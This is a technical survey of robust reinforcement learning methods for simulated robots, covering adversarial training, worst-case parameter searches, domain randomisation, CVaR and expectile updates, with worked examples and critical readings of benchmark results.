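The first inequality holds because removing the penalty cannot lower the return, and the second because the new policy is optimal for the penalised problem. The argument assumes that each round solves its penalised problem exactly. A second theorem shows that the robust update with this penalty is still a γ-contraction.

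The penalty makes the policy step easier, but the minimisation over kernels remains. To handle it, the practical method trains an ensemble of neural networks that each predict a normal distribution over next states and rewards, then uses the model that gives the lowest target for each state-action pair. The models tend to agree where the dataset is dense, so the update there is close to the ordinary one. They differ more where data are scarce, which lowers the targets, and the policy learns to avoid those regions.

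This set has no radius and no stated probability of containing the true kernel. If all the models make the same mistake, comparing them won't reveal it. Choosing the lowest of several noisy estimates can also make the targets too low. Suppose five models all predict the correct distribution in the example, and the program draws one next state from each. The lowest of the five values averages 2.1, although the expected value under each model is 6.8.

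The method averaged 89.1 on 18 datasets from D4RL, a standard collection of recorded runs by simulated robots. The best earlier method, PMDB, averaged 88.2. The new method scored higher than PMDB on 11 of the datasets, but one dataset, where it scored 96.4 and PMDB 79.9, accounts for the whole difference in the averages.

The test of the worst-case step itself gave a clearer result. When the method picked a model at random instead of the worst one, scores fell on all 18 datasets, by 1.2% to 72%, and varied more between runs. All these scores come from the unmodified simulators, so they show that the worst-case step protects against errors in models learned from limited data, but not how the policies would cope with a heavier robot or a worn joint.

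## Adversaries that choose the simulator's parameters

When engineers can change a simulator during training, they can train a second learner, the adversary, to change it in ways that lower the policy's return, instead of minimising over next-state distributions. The adversary plays the part of nature, and the changes it is allowed to make define the uncertainty set. This also works in deterministic simulators, where KL balls have no effect, since changing a force or mass still changes the next state.

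### Opponents that push the robot or take over its motors

In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) trained a policy against a second network that applies forces to the robot. The two networks learn in turn, and the adversary's reward is the negative of the policy's. The method, RARL, treats errors in the model as extra forces. For example, a 10-newton push accelerates a 1 kg cart at 10 m/s². If the cart really weighs 1.25 kg, it accelerates at only 8 m/s², as if a 2-newton force were holding back the lighter cart.

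An adversary that can push with 2 newtons can therefore imitate the extra mass, but it can also do things that no mass could, such as push while the motor is off, or push forwards in one state and backwards in the next. The uncertainty set contains every kernel that the permitted forces can produce, with a separate choice of force in each state, so it is s-rectangular and larger than the set produced by a range of masses.

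In tests on five simulated tasks, RARL's policies coped better with changed conditions than the baseline's and also performed better without an adversary. Later comparisons were much less favourable to RARL.

Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, let the adversary act only through the robot's own motors. In their first version, the adversary takes over with probability α at each step and chooses any action it likes. If q(s,a) is the reward for action a plus the discounted expected value of the next state, the robust update is

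$$v(s)=(1-\alpha)\max_a q(s,a)+\alpha\min_b q(s,b).$$

The corresponding uncertainty set resembles a contamination set of weight α, except that the robot's own actions must be able to cause the bad outcome. In the corridor, this adversary can only drive the cart one step towards the stairs, whereas a contamination set can send it straight from metre 3 to the stairs at metre 10. For fixed state values, the best action in each state is the same as without an adversary. The robust policy differs because the adversary lowers the value of states near the stairs, where one wrong action does a lot of harm.

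Tessler and colleagues prove that some deterministic policy is optimal for this version. Their algorithm finds the best policy against the current adversary, then moves the adversary a fraction η of the way towards the worst action in each state. Each round multiplies the error by 1 − η + γη. When γ = 0.9, this factor is 0.9 for full steps (η = 1) and 0.99 for η = 0.1. Small steps take more computation because they need more rounds, each of which includes solving a complete decision problem, but Tessler and colleagues expect them to be less sensitive to errors.

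In the second version, the robot performs (1 − α)a + αb at every step, where a is the policy's action and b is the adversary's. This resembles a constant interfering force rather than the occasional shove of the first version. Here the best policy may have to randomise. Suppose actions lie between −1 and 1, α is ½, and the reward is the size of the performed action, |a + b|/2. The adversary can cancel any fixed action by choosing b = −a, which leaves a reward of 0. If the policy chooses 1 or −1 by tossing a coin, the expected reward is ½ whatever the adversary does. Many robot-control algorithms train deterministic policies, which cannot randomise.

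Action-robust training also improved the performance of simulated robots when nothing disturbed them. Tessler and colleagues suggest it acts as regularisation. But an adversary that works only through the motors can't make the floor slippery, so other methods let the adversary change the simulator's physics directly.

### Searching over physical parameters

In *Wasserstein Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Abdullah, Ren and colleagues (2019) search over the simulator's parameters φ. The uncertainty set contains the kernels that the simulator can produce within a given average Wasserstein distance of the reference dynamics. Because the same φ applies in every state, the dynamics in different states can't be chosen independently, and the method doesn't use a robust Bellman update.

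Many simulators can't report how the return changes with φ. The method therefore runs the simulator with randomly shifted parameters and estimates the gradient g from the resulting returns. It uses a similar procedure to estimate a matrix H of second derivatives, which describes how quickly the dynamics move away from the reference. Near the reference parameters φ₀, the squared distance is roughly ½(φ − φ₀)ᵀH(φ − φ₀). If this must not exceed ε, the most damaging small change is

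$$\varphi-\varphi_0=-\sqrt{\frac{2\varepsilon}{g^{\top}H^{-1}g}}\;H^{-1}g .$$

Suppose the return falls by 4 per unit of mass and 3 per unit of friction, H is diagonal with entries 8 and 2, and ε is 0.01. Nature then raises mass by 0.028 and friction by 0.083. It changes friction three times as much, although the return is more sensitive to mass, because a change in friction uses a quarter as much of the budget as an equal change in mass.

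Tanabe, Fukuchi and colleagues (2022), in *Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method...*, introduced M2TD3, which avoids these extra simulator runs. Its uncertainty set is a range for one to three physical parameters ω, such as a pole's mass between 1 and 31 when the default is 4.9. Nature picks ω once and keeps it for the whole episode. The method extends TD3, an ordinary algorithm that trains a deterministic policy together with value networks, by making ω an input to those networks. They learn to satisfy

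$$Q(s,a,\omega)=r_\omega(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb E_{s'\sim P_\omega(\cdot\mid s,a)}\big[Q(s',\pi(s'),\omega)\big].$$

For a fixed ω, this is an ordinary Bellman equation, so one recorded next state gives an unbiased target and the double-sampling problem disappears. Training repeats three steps:

1. Draw ω for an episode and store it with every transition.
2. Fit Q to a random batch of stored transitions.
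3. At every second update, change the policy to raise the batch's average Q, and change the current guess at the worst ω to lower it.

The worst-case step is a gradient step on at most three numbers for the whole batch of 100 transitions, whereas a robust Bellman update would solve 100 inner problems. But the program has to learn the policy's value for every ω in the range, and it needs a simulator that can run with any of these values. The average in the third step also uses states that the robot reached under other parameters. To reduce this mismatch, Tanabe and colleagues draw ω uniformly for the first 100,000 steps and then increasingly close to the suspected worst values.

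They tested the method on 19 tasks, with ten training runs for each. The table shows results for four of the tasks. Domain randomisation draws ω at random without optimising for the worst case, and plain TD3 trains only at the default parameters.

| Task and uncertain parameters | TD3, worst case | Domain randomisation, worst case | M2TD3, worst case | Domain randomisation, average | M2TD3, average |
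|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum, pole mass | 24 | 318 | 822 | 932 | 966 |
| Ant, torso and leg mass | 1,590 | 1,640 | 4,130 | 6,320 | 5,440 |
| HalfCheetah, friction 0.1 to 4 | −340 | 3,190 | 3,140 | 5,930 | 3,890 |
| HalfCheetah, friction 0.1 to 3 | 30 | 6,760 | 5,270 | 8,110 | 6,000 |

M2TD3 had the better worst case on 13 of the 19 tasks, while domain randomisation had the better average on 13. In the last row, M2TD3's worst case is lower than domain randomisation's. An exact worst-case method could not do worse on this measure, so M2TD3 must have stopped at a poor policy. Tanabe and colleagues attribute this to the max-min problem being harder to optimise than an average.

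The M2TD3 paper also compares its approach with M3DDPG, which lets the adversary choose a new ω at every step. When both used DDPG as the underlying algorithm, the version with a fixed ω had the better worst case on 17 of the 19 tasks. The tests kept ω fixed during each episode, so they did not include the step-to-step changes that M3DDPG had trained against.

### Learners that chase each other

RARL had worse worst-case performance than domain randomisation on 18 of those 19 tasks. Tanabe and colleagues had adapted RARL so that its adversary chose physical parameters instead of forces, and built it on DDPG, which is weaker than TD3. But their own method beat RARL on all 19 tasks when it was also built on DDPG, so the weaker base doesn't fully explain RARL's results.

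When the policy and the adversary take turns playing their best replies, they can move away from the solution. Suppose the policy chooses x to maximise y² − x² + 3xy, and the adversary chooses y to minimise it. The solution is x = y = 0. If y starts at 1, the policy's best reply is x = 1.5, the adversary's best reply to that is y = −2.25, and the next two replies are x = −3.4 and y = 5.1, each further from zero than the last. If both players instead take gradient steps at the same time, with a step size of 0.1, the distance to the solution shrinks by about 15% per step.

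Simultaneous steps are therefore better in this example, but they can also spiral away, as they did in the three-state example. That problem lacks the squared terms that pull each player back towards zero here. RARL also has a value network that doesn't receive the adversary's choice as an input, so its estimates go out of date whenever the adversary changes.

### Adversaries that are too strong

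If the adversary can push with 12 newtons and the cart's motor with only 10, the cart never reaches its goal. Every policy then earns the same reward, so the learner has no reward differences to learn from. Even with weaker forces, an adversary that learns faster than the policy can cause the same problem early in training.

*Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2019) studied simulated driving and gave the adversary a reward that was not simply the negative of the policy's. The researchers then froze each trained policy and trained a new adversary to disturb its steering and acceleration. The ordinary policy began with a high reward and no collisions, but deteriorated quickly as the adversary improved. RARL's rewards were similar to the ordinary policy's, while the policy trained with the modified adversary reward still had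 no collisions.

Another remedy is to treat performance when there is no adversary as a separate goal. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) trains one value network for the undisturbed robot and another for the robot under attack, then uses a weighted combination of the two to update the policy. Their gradients often conflict, so the method removes the conflicting part by projection.

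Lee and Lee (2026), in *Taming the Adversary*, make the adversary pay for the size of its disturbances. Their method, MMDDPG, replaces the usual objective with a ratio:

$$\min_\pi\max_\mu\;\frac{\mathbb E\big[\sum_t\gamma^t c_t\big]}{\mathbb E\big[\sum_t\gamma^t\lVert w_t\rVert^2\big]},$$

where c is the cost to the policy and w the force that the adversary μ applies. The idea comes from H-infinity control, in which engineers limit how strongly a system amplifies disturbances. The method takes the logarithm, which turns the ratio into a difference and makes the gradients simple. The policy's gradient is the usual one divided by the current cost, so the new objective directly changes only the adversary's behaviour.

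If the robot starts at its target and the total cost is 2w², the ratio of cost to w² is 2 for a force of any size, so the adversary gains nothing by pushing harder. But a robot arm usually starts away from its target and has a cost even when nothing disturbs it. With a cost of 4 + 2w², the ratio is 6 at w = 1 and 402 at w = 0.1, so the adversary does best by hardly pushing at all. Adding a positive constant to the cost strengthens this preference for tiny forces, although Lee and Lee suggest doing so when costs might be negative and say that it preserves the solution. Their program also adds random exploration noise to the adversary's forces, so some of the robustness may come from training with noise.

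In their tests, MMDDPG and RARL did about equally well on Reacher, a two-joint arm. On Pusher, where an arm moves an object across a table, MMDDPG had the lowest average cost and varied least between runs. It also performed best under changes to joint damping and motor gearing. The disturbances in these tests were random, so the results don't show how the policies would do against the worst ones. Training lasted only 100,000 steps, compared with two to five million for M2TD3.

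### A local minimum for nature

Gradient steps can leave nature at parameters that are worse than their neighbours but not the worst in the set. Suppose a robot does badly with a very light load and even worse with a very heavy one. If the search starts among light loads, gradient steps keep it there, and the policy learns to handle light loads. The estimated worst-case return is then too high, and nothing in training reveals the error.

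The worst-case parameter value can also change abruptly. On HalfCheetah, the worst friction value switched among 0.1, 0.5 and 4.0 as M2TD3 trained. The best policy may be one for which two distant parameter values are equally bad, and a single estimate of the worst case can't represent both.

M2TD3 therefore keeps five guesses at the worst-case parameters. Each update trains the policy against the guess with the lowest estimated return and moves only that guess. A guess is replaced with a random one if it comes too close to another or has the lowest estimated return less than about 5% of the time. On the inverted pendulum, worst-case reward was 577 with one guess, 822 with five and 907 with ten. The standard errors were around 100, so the trend is plausible but uncertain. Replacing rarely used guesses also seemed to matter, since the reward fell to 541 without it. Replacing guesses that were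 close together did not help.

For adversaries that are neural networks, the equivalent is to train several of them. Zouitine and colleagues cite a 2020 method, RAP, that trains the policy against a population of adversaries for this reason. *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* (2023) also trains a group, but updates only the k adversaries that hurt the policy most. Its policies held up well against new adversaries trained to defeat them, while RARL's single adversary was enough for robustness to simple noise. Updating the whole group worked surprisingly badly, even against the group's worst member, possibly because the adversaries all adapt to the same policy and lose their variety.

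### Parameters that can change only slowly

A fixed ω is too restrictive for a rod that wears down, and a free choice at every step is too pessimistic. Time-constrained robust decision processes lie between the two. The parameters, now called ψ, may move by at most L per step. Zouitine and colleagues make ψ part of the state and let nature choose only the change b:

$$v_{k+1}(s,\psi)=\max_{\phi}\min_{\lVert b\rVert\le L}\mathbb E_{a\sim\phi}\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb E_{s'\sim P_{\psi+b}(\cdot\mid s,a)}\,v_k(s',\psi+b)\Big].$$

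Here φ gives the action probabilities. The update is a γ-contraction, but the policy it produces needs access to ψ. The convergence guarantee therefore covers only the variant with parameter access, not the stacked and plain variants described in the first section.

For these two, a separate theorem limits how much a policy's robust return can change as the kernel drifts. If next-state distributions change by at most L_P per step in L1 distance and rewards stay the same, the return changes by at most γL_P/(1 − γ)² per step. With γ = 0.99 and L_P = 0.001, this limit is 9.9 per step. If no return exceeds 100, the bound is uninformative after about ten steps. In a deterministic simulator, even a tiny change in an object's mass can change the next state, which makes the L1 distance 2, its maximum, so the bound is uninformative from the first step.

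Zouitine and colleagues added the limit to both RARL and M2TD3. They scaled three parameters to lie between 0 and 1 and set L to 0.001, so nature needs at least 1,000 steps to move one parameter across its range. They report scores as

$$\frac{\text{score}-\text{score of TD3}}{\lvert\text{score of M2TD3}-\text{score of TD3}\rvert},$$

which makes TD3 0 and M2TD3 1 on every robot. The table averages these scores over five simulated robots. For the first column, the researchers trained a new slow-moving adversary against each finished policy for five million steps. The other two columns use a grid of 1,000 fixed parameter settings.

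| Method | Worst case, slowly changing parameters | Worst case, fixed parameters | Average, fixed parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Domain randomisation | 1.47 | 0.52 | 1.68 |
| RARL | −0.08 | 0.33 | −0.30 |
| M2TD3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| M2TD3 with parameter access | 1.39 | 1.31 | 1.40 |
| Time-constrained RARL, plain | 1.46 | 0.92 | 1.53 |
| Time-constrained RARL, stacked | 1.78 | 0.92 | 1.81 |
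| Time-constrained RARL with parameter access | 2.54 | 0.86 | 2.66 |
| Time-constrained M2TD3, plain | 2.90 | 1.02 | 2.91 |
| Time-constrained M2TD3, stacked | 2.10 | 0.58 | 2.23 |
| Time-constrained M2TD3 with parameter access | 3.07 | 0.39 | 3.12 |

Limiting how fast the adversary could change the parameters during training clearly improved performance against slow changes. In this test, the time-limited version of M2TD3 that couldn't observe the parameters did almost as well as the one that could, which is useful for an engineer who can't measure wear on a real machine. When the parameters were fixed, its worst-case performance was about the same as that of the original M2TD3.

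The first and last columns are nearly identical for most methods. That would make sense if test episodes began with random parameters, because an adversary this slow could hardly change them before the episode ended. The first column would then mostly measure average performance, which would also explain why domain randomisation beats M2TD3 there.

The scores behind these averages also vary widely between robots. In the first column, time-constrained M2TD3 with parameter access scored 7.79 on Hopper but 1.49 on Walker, partly because the scale magnifies differences on robots where M2TD3 barely improves on TD3. On Ant, plain time-constrained M2TD3 scored −0.06 in the worst case over fixed parameters, no better than ordinary training.

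### Solving one ordinary problem after another

The last approach separates the two learners completely. Incremental worst-case search, or IWOCS, which Zouitine and colleagues built on the equivalence between fixed and changing kernels, trains only on ordinary problems:

1. Solve the ordinary problem for the newest kernel on the list, starting with the nominal one.
2. Give each state-action pair the lowest of its optimal values over all the kernels listed so far, and take the action with the highest result.
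3. Search the uncertainty set for the kernel that is worst for this policy.
4. Stop if the policy's return under that kernel matches the predicted value. Otherwise add the kernel to the list and repeat.

For (s,a)-rectangular sets, the predicted value is never below the best robust value, because a planner who knows the kernel can do at least as well as one who doesn't. The policy's return under its worst kernel is never above the best robust value. So if the two are equal, and steps 1 and 3 are exact, the policy is optimal.

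They are not guaranteed to match. The predictions can only fall as the list grows, so they converge, but possibly to a value that is too high. This happens in the three-state example, where both actions share one p between 0.3 and 0.9, so the set is only s-rectangular. At the nominal p = 0.6 and γ = 0.9, action 1 is worth 2.84 and action 2 is worth 2.66. The worst kernel for always taking action 1 has p = 0.3, under which the optimal values are 2.96 and 3.32. The lowest values over the list are still 2.84 and 2.66, so the policy doesn't change, and the search finds p = 0.3 again. The method therefore keeps a policy that guarantees 1.42, although choosing between the actions by coin toss guarantees 2.37. The listed values are too optimistic because each is computed as if the planner will know the kernel from the next step on.

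If nature can choose a separate probability for each action, as in the earlier policy-iteration example, the method can find the right answer in two rounds. It also found the worst wind strength in the grid with windy corridors after two rounds.

Zouitine and colleagues count the computation for M rounds as M ordinary solutions plus one inner problem per state-action pair in each round. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, that is 10,000 inner problems per round, compared with 700,000 for the 70 sweeps of robust value iteration at γ = 0.9. However, evaluating a policy under its worst kernel usually takes repeated sweeps too. Seventy sweeps over one action per state would require 70,000 inner problems per round, so the method would solve fewer than robust value iteration only if it finished in under ten rounds.

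For robots, the method trains a new soft actor-critic policy for each kernel and uses an evolutionary search to find the next kernel. It must keep all the policies and value networks. Each network is reliable only in states like those it trained on, so another model checks whether the current state is similar to them. If no network trained on similar states, a policy trained with domain randomisation takes over. The policies together received four or five million training steps, the same number M2TD3 used for one policy.

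On 11 tasks, with the same normalisation, the method's worst-case score averaged 1.88, compared with 1.00 for M2TD3 and 0.70 for domain randomisation. Its average-case score was 3.01, compared with 0.45 for M2TD3 and 1.21 for domain randomisation. Two Hopper tasks, with worst-case scores of 6.34 and 4.64, account for most of the worst-case advantage. The method's mean worst-case score on the other nine tasks is 1.08. The method and M2TD3 also build on different ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms, which may explain part of the gain.

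The search for the next kernel was a weak point. All ten runs on a humanoid that has to stand up found the same first worst case, where the initial policy scored about 57,000. Four runs then found those parameters again and stopped at that score. The other six found new kernels and finished with worst-case scores between 69,000 and 75,000.

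## Training without a worst-case search, and how the approaches compare

IWOCS has a fallback for states unlike any in its training, a policy trained with domain randomisation. That policy comes from a procedure with no adversary, no dual variable and no search for a worst kernel. Before each episode, the program draws new values for the simulator's uncertain parameters, usually uniformly from their ranges, and keeps them until the episode ends. An ordinary algorithm then learns from all the episodes as if they came from a single environment. The objective is

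$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb E_{P\sim U(\mathcal P)}\big[J(\pi,P)\big],$$

where U is the uniform distribution over the parameter range and J(π, P) is the return of policy π under kernel P.

Domain randomisation draws a few random numbers per episode, which takes almost no time. In *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Foffano, Russo and Proutiere, 2025), the ordinary algorithm PPO took about 30 minutes to train on a laptop, both with and without domain randomisation.

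### Why a good average gives no floor

Suppose p is uniformly distributed between 0.3 and 0.9 in the three-state example, so its average is 0.6. Each policy's return is linear in p, so its average return equals its return at p = 0.6. Domain randomisation therefore gives the same policy as training on the nominal kernel alone. That policy always takes action 1, which has an average return of 2.84 but guarantees only 1.42, while the coin toss guarantees 2.37.

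A high average return limits how many environments a policy can fail in, but the failures can still be severe. If returns lie between 0 and 100 and average 95, the policy could have a return of zero in 5% of the environments. When three uncertain parameters are drawn uniformly and independently, all three fall in the worst tenth of their ranges in one draw out of a thousand. A run of five million steps has about 5,000 full-length episodes, so only about five would use such a combination. A policy that fails completely in those episodes loses about 0.1% of its average return, which is too little to affect training noticeably.

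The average also depends on a distribution that usually nobody has estimated. In the *RRLS* benchmark suite (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024), the pole of the inverted pendulum has a default mass of 4.9 and a range from 1 to 31. Under uniform sampling, 87% of training episodes use a pole heavier than the default.

Some sets of environments are hard for both objectives, because they require opposite commands from a policy that cannot tell them apart. Zhang, Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *BAPR*, reversed three of HalfCheetah's six motor commands and changed which three every 250 steps. SAC earned 2,287 on average. Their method, which uses recent transitions to infer which motors are reversed and then corrects the commands, earned 3,297 with the same number of interactions used to train the controller, but it needed a separately trained estimator and a list of the possible reversals.

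Some papers use "robust" for objectives other than the worst case. In *Robust Successor Features*, Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues (2026) call the worst case overly pessimistic and instead maximise the expected return over the uncertainty set. They write each kernel as a weighted combination of fixed features and learn a function that predicts returns for any weights. On a grid task, the policy chose correctly 93.6% of the time for unseen combinations of rewards and dynamics. But the method needs the new kernel's weights, which is a form of parameter access, and its error bound grows with the distance between those weights and the ones used in training.

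### ADARL: sampled dynamics and a smaller network

ADARL adds a limit on the policy's complexity to this kind of sampling. Li and colleagues argue that a large network fits accidental features of the sampled dynamics, while a very small one cannot represent a good policy. They measure size by the rank of a weight matrix. A singular value decomposition writes the matrix as a sum of simple patterns, each multiplied by a singular value that gives its strength, and the rank is the number of patterns. Training repeats these steps:

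1. Run the policy under dynamics drawn at random from a Wasserstein ball around a central model, and store the transitions.
2. Update the policy and its value estimates with SAC.
3. After every million updates (700,000 for the two-legged Walker2d), list the singular values from largest to smallest. Keep as many as possible without their sum exceeding 98% of the total.
4. Rebuild the layer with only the patterns that remain, and continue training.

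The program enforces the new rank by inserting a narrow linear layer between two existing ones. A full 64-by-64 matrix has 4,096 entries, while a rank-10 version needs 1,280.

The selection rule keeps as many of the largest singular values as it can without their sum exceeding 98% of the total. For singular values of 6, 3, 0.9 and 0.1, it keeps only the first two, which make up 90% of the total, because the first three make up 99%. The full set always makes up 100%, so each application of the rule lowers the rank by at least one. Li and colleagues say that the method keeps the old rank if no lower one fits well enough, but their pseudocode contains no such check. They report that, with a suitable threshold, the rank on Walker2d and Hopper approached the value that Tiwari and coauthors had identified earlier.

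The theoretical argument concerns a linear value function with weights θ. If $\theta_r$ is the solution at rank r and θ° the solution for the true kernel, then

$$\lVert\theta_r-\theta^\circ\rVert\ \le\ \frac{1}{\sigma_r}\,\lVert b-b^\circ\rVert+\text{bias}(r)+O(L\epsilon).$$

Here $\sigma_r$ is the smallest singular value kept, b − b° is the error that the sampled dynamics cause in the regression targets, ε is the radius, and L describes how quickly the features change. Keeping weak patterns makes $\sigma_r$ small and magnifies the error, while dropping patterns raises the bias. This trade-off explains why a smaller model can estimate values more accurately, but it gives no information about the return under the worst kernel. One of the theorem's assumptions also implies that the true system has full rank, so under that assumption there is no lower "true" rank to find.

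### What ADARL's results measure

Li and colleagues compared ADARL with RNAC, the actor-critic method whose uncertainty sets make the inner problem easy to solve. They also compared it with Parseval regularisation, which keeps the rows of weight matrices close to orthogonal, and with the method of Tiwari and coauthors, which adds a sparse layer and has no robust component.

| Robot | ADARL | RNAC | Parseval | Tiwari and coauthors |
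|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,110 | 1,542 | 1,411 | 1,850 |
| Walker2d | 3,992 | 1,907 | 2,368 | 3,281 |
| Ant | 3,067 | 1,022 | 2,063 | 2,720 |
| Humanoid | 5,429 | 2,351 | 458 | 5,255 |

All these scores measure ordinary performance on the fixed nominal dynamics after training on varied dynamics. A robust policy might reasonably score lower there. The method of Tiwari and coauthors also beat RNAC on all four robots, which suggests that much of RNAC's shortfall does not come from how it handles uncertainty. RNAC ran with its original PPO-based trainer, while the other methods used SAC. ADARL's lead over the method of Tiwari and coauthors is within the reported spread on Hopper and Humanoid.

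Tests that change torso and foot lengths in Hopper and Walker2d are more relevant. ADARL did better than the method of Tiwari and coauthors in most of them, but these tests did not include RNAC.

The experiments also differ from the method as described, because Li and colleagues varied body lengths, gravity and wind along a sine wave from episode to episode instead of drawing kernels from a Wasserstein ball. A sine wave changes slowly near its extremes, so about 41% of the episodes fall in the outer fifth of the range, twice as many as with uniform draws. This may provide some extra protection. But Hopper's torso and foot lengths follow the same wave, so training never combines a long torso with a short foot.

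This procedure does not minimise over kernels, and its objective is still an average. ADARL has no convergence guarantee. Li and colleagues present it as needing less computation than worst-case methods, but they report no training times. Their training curves show ADARL overtaking SAC with a fixed rank under the same varying dynamics, which is some evidence that the smaller network helps.

### Optimising the worst fraction of outcomes

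Tail-risk methods lie between the average and the worst case. The conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level α is the average return over the worst fraction α of outcomes. At α = 1 it is the average over all outcomes, and as α approaches 0 it approaches the worst possible outcome.

CVaR is itself a worst case over reweightings. For a random return Z,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z)=\min_{\xi}\Big\{\mathbb E[\xi Z]\ :\ 0\le\xi\le\tfrac1\alpha,\ \ \mathbb E[\xi]=1\Big\}.$$

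Nature may multiply the probability of any outcome by up to 1/α, and the return is lowest when it shifts as much probability as it can to the worst outcomes. In the earlier example, with values 10, 6 and 0 and probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the worst quarter of the probability is 0.2 at value 0 and 0.05 at value 6, so the CVaR at α = 0.25 is 0.05 × 6/0.25 = 1.2. The formula that Lu and colleagues derived for total variation sets with a state of value zero also averages over the worst outcomes. At radius 0.1, it is 0.9 times the average over the worst 90% of next states.

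EPOpt applies CVaR to environments by drawing parameters as in domain randomisation and training only on the worst fraction α of the runs. In the three-state example, the worst runs for "always action 1" are those with the lowest values of p. Their average p is 0.3 + 0.3α, which is below ½ whenever α is below two thirds, and the coin toss is then the best policy. Training on the worst half of the environments therefore finds the exact worst-case policy here, while domain randomisation does not.

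Tail training still doesn't guarantee a minimum level of performance in general. At α = 0.1, the corner that receives one draw in a thousand gets at most 1% of the weight. The program also discards nine out of ten runs, so it needs ten times as many simulated runs for the same amount of training data. If the outcome of a single run is random, the worst runs also include unlucky ones in easy environments.

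Applying CVaR to runs under one nominal kernel protects differently, because the factor of 1/α limits how much more likely an entire run can become. With α = 0.1 and 1,000 steps, one bad transition can become up to ten times as likely, but a change spread evenly over the run makes each transition only 0.23% more likely. CVaR used this way therefore protects better against rare accidents than against a heavier payload, which affects every step. Runs that the nominal kernel cannot produce stay impossible, as in a KL ball.

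### Generating hard trajectories

To avoid discarding runs, Foffano and colleagues generate bad ones directly. Their method, AD-RRL, uses a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from recorded trajectories and can then turn pure noise into new ones. It needs only the nominal simulator and no list of uncertain parameters. Each round has four steps:

1. Run the current policy in the simulator and store the data.
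2. Train the diffusion model on the data, along with a second network that predicts a trajectory's total reward.
3. Generate new trajectories from recorded starting states, and at every denoising step shift the states in the direction that lowers the predicted reward.
4. Train the policy on the generated trajectories with an ordinary actor-critic algorithm.

If $\mu_i$ is the model's prediction at denoising step i, $\Sigma_i$ the covariance of the noise there and $g_i$ the gradient of the predicted reward, the guided step draws from a normal distribution with mean $\mu_i-c_i\Sigma_i g_i$, where

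$$c_i=\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\alpha)}{N\,g_i^{\top}\Sigma_i g_i}}$$

and N is the number of steps. With α = 0.1 and 50 steps, for instance, each shift is 0.3 standard deviations.

Foffano and colleagues choose this size so that no trajectory becomes more than 1/α times as likely, as the CVaR formula requires. But in their proof they check the likelihood ratio only at the centre of the shifted distribution. Half the draws at each step lie further out in the same direction, where the ratio is higher, so the limit does not hold for every trajectory. The chosen size does keep the KL divergence between guided and unguided trajectories to at most ln(1/α), or 2.3 at α = 0.1, so AD-RRL is closer to a KL method than to CVaR.

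The generated trajectories are also only ten steps long. The limit applies to each trajectory separately, so over a 1,000-step episode the policy trains against much larger distortions than the CVaR of the whole return would allow. Because the guidance covers only ten steps, it may also not account for a mistake that makes the robot fall later.

As with DR-SAC, it is unclear where the protection comes from when the simulator is deterministic. If the diffusion model matched such a simulator perfectly, the guidance could change only the policy's random actions. Any robustness to different physics must therefore come from the diffusion model's errors, which allow it to generate states that the simulator would not reach.

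Foffano and colleagues tested each method after training by changing masses, friction, gravity and motor strength. In their plots, AD-RRL mostly did as well as or better than domain randomisation, M2TD3 and the other methods. Its performance fell under extreme changes, such as a very heavy cart under the inverted pendulum. All methods trained for 1.5 million steps in this comparison, but when the methods without a learned model trained for three million, M2TD3 overtook AD-RRL on the perturbed Walker.

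### What an entropy bonus protects against

SAC adds a bonus for random behaviour, λ times the entropy of the policy's action probabilities. Zouitine and colleagues mention in the RRLS paper that this bonus makes SAC robust. For changes in the rewards, there is an exact result. If φ contains the action probabilities and q the action values in a state, then

$$\sum_a\phi(a)\,q(a)+\lambda H(\phi)=\min_{\psi}\sum_a\phi(a)\big[q(a)-\lambda\ln\psi(a)\big],$$

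where H is the entropy and ψ can be any probability distribution over the actions. Nature has to add −λ ln ψ(a) to the reward of each action. It does the least good by choosing ψ = φ, which gives the smallest additions to the actions that the policy takes most often. A policy that is optimal with the entropy bonus is therefore exactly optimal against this set of reward changes.

The identity doesn't give a guarantee for transition kernels, and the three-state example shows why. At the nominal p = 0.6 and γ = 0.9, action 1 is better than action 2 by 0.18 per choice. With λ = 0.2, the best policy takes action 1 with probability 0.71. The table compares that policy's robust return for two uncertainty sets with the same nominal kernel.

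| Uncertainty set | Always action 1 | With the entropy bonus | Best robust policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared p from 0.3 to 0.9 | 1.42 | 1.97 | 2.37 |
| Separate ranges, 0.3 to 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.7 | 1.42 | 1.15 | 1.42 |

An entropy bonus improves the worst-case return when the same uncertain probability applies to both actions, because randomising between them then protects against the worst value of that probability. When each action's probability has its own range, the bonus lowers the worst-case return. It does not depend on the uncertainty set, so it encourages randomising in both problems.

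### Expectile updates

An expectile is a kind of average that gives more weight to errors on one side. To learn a low expectile, a program sets τ below ½, then multiplies the usual update by τ when the observed target is above its current estimate and by 1 − τ when the target is below. This method needs only one recorded next state per transition and doesn't use a dual variable or an adversary.

The resulting estimate m satisfies

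$$\tau\,\mathbb E\big[(V-m)_+\big]=(1-\tau)\,\mathbb E\big[(m-V)_+\big],$$

where V is the value of the next state and the subscript + replaces negative numbers with zero. For the next states worth 10, 6 and 0, τ = 0.25 gives m = 4.86, compared with the nominal 6.8. This is the ordinary average after tripling the weight of the worst state and normalising.

Unlike the entropy bonus, this update does solve a robust problem over kernels. Suppose that nature may reweight the nominal next states, but the largest weight may be at most (1 − τ)/τ times the smallest. After scaling, all the weights w lie between τ and 1 − τ, and so

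$$\mathbb E\big[w\,(V-m)\big]\ \ge\ \tau\,\mathbb E\big[(V-m)_+\big]-(1-\tau)\,\mathbb E\big[(m-V)_+\big]=0 .$$

So m is the lowest average that any allowed reweighting can produce, and the update's weights produce it. Each state-action pair has its own set of allowed reweightings, so the full uncertainty set is (s,a)-rectangular and the earlier convergence proof applies. With values stored in a table, exact expectile updates are a γ-contraction and converge to the robust value.

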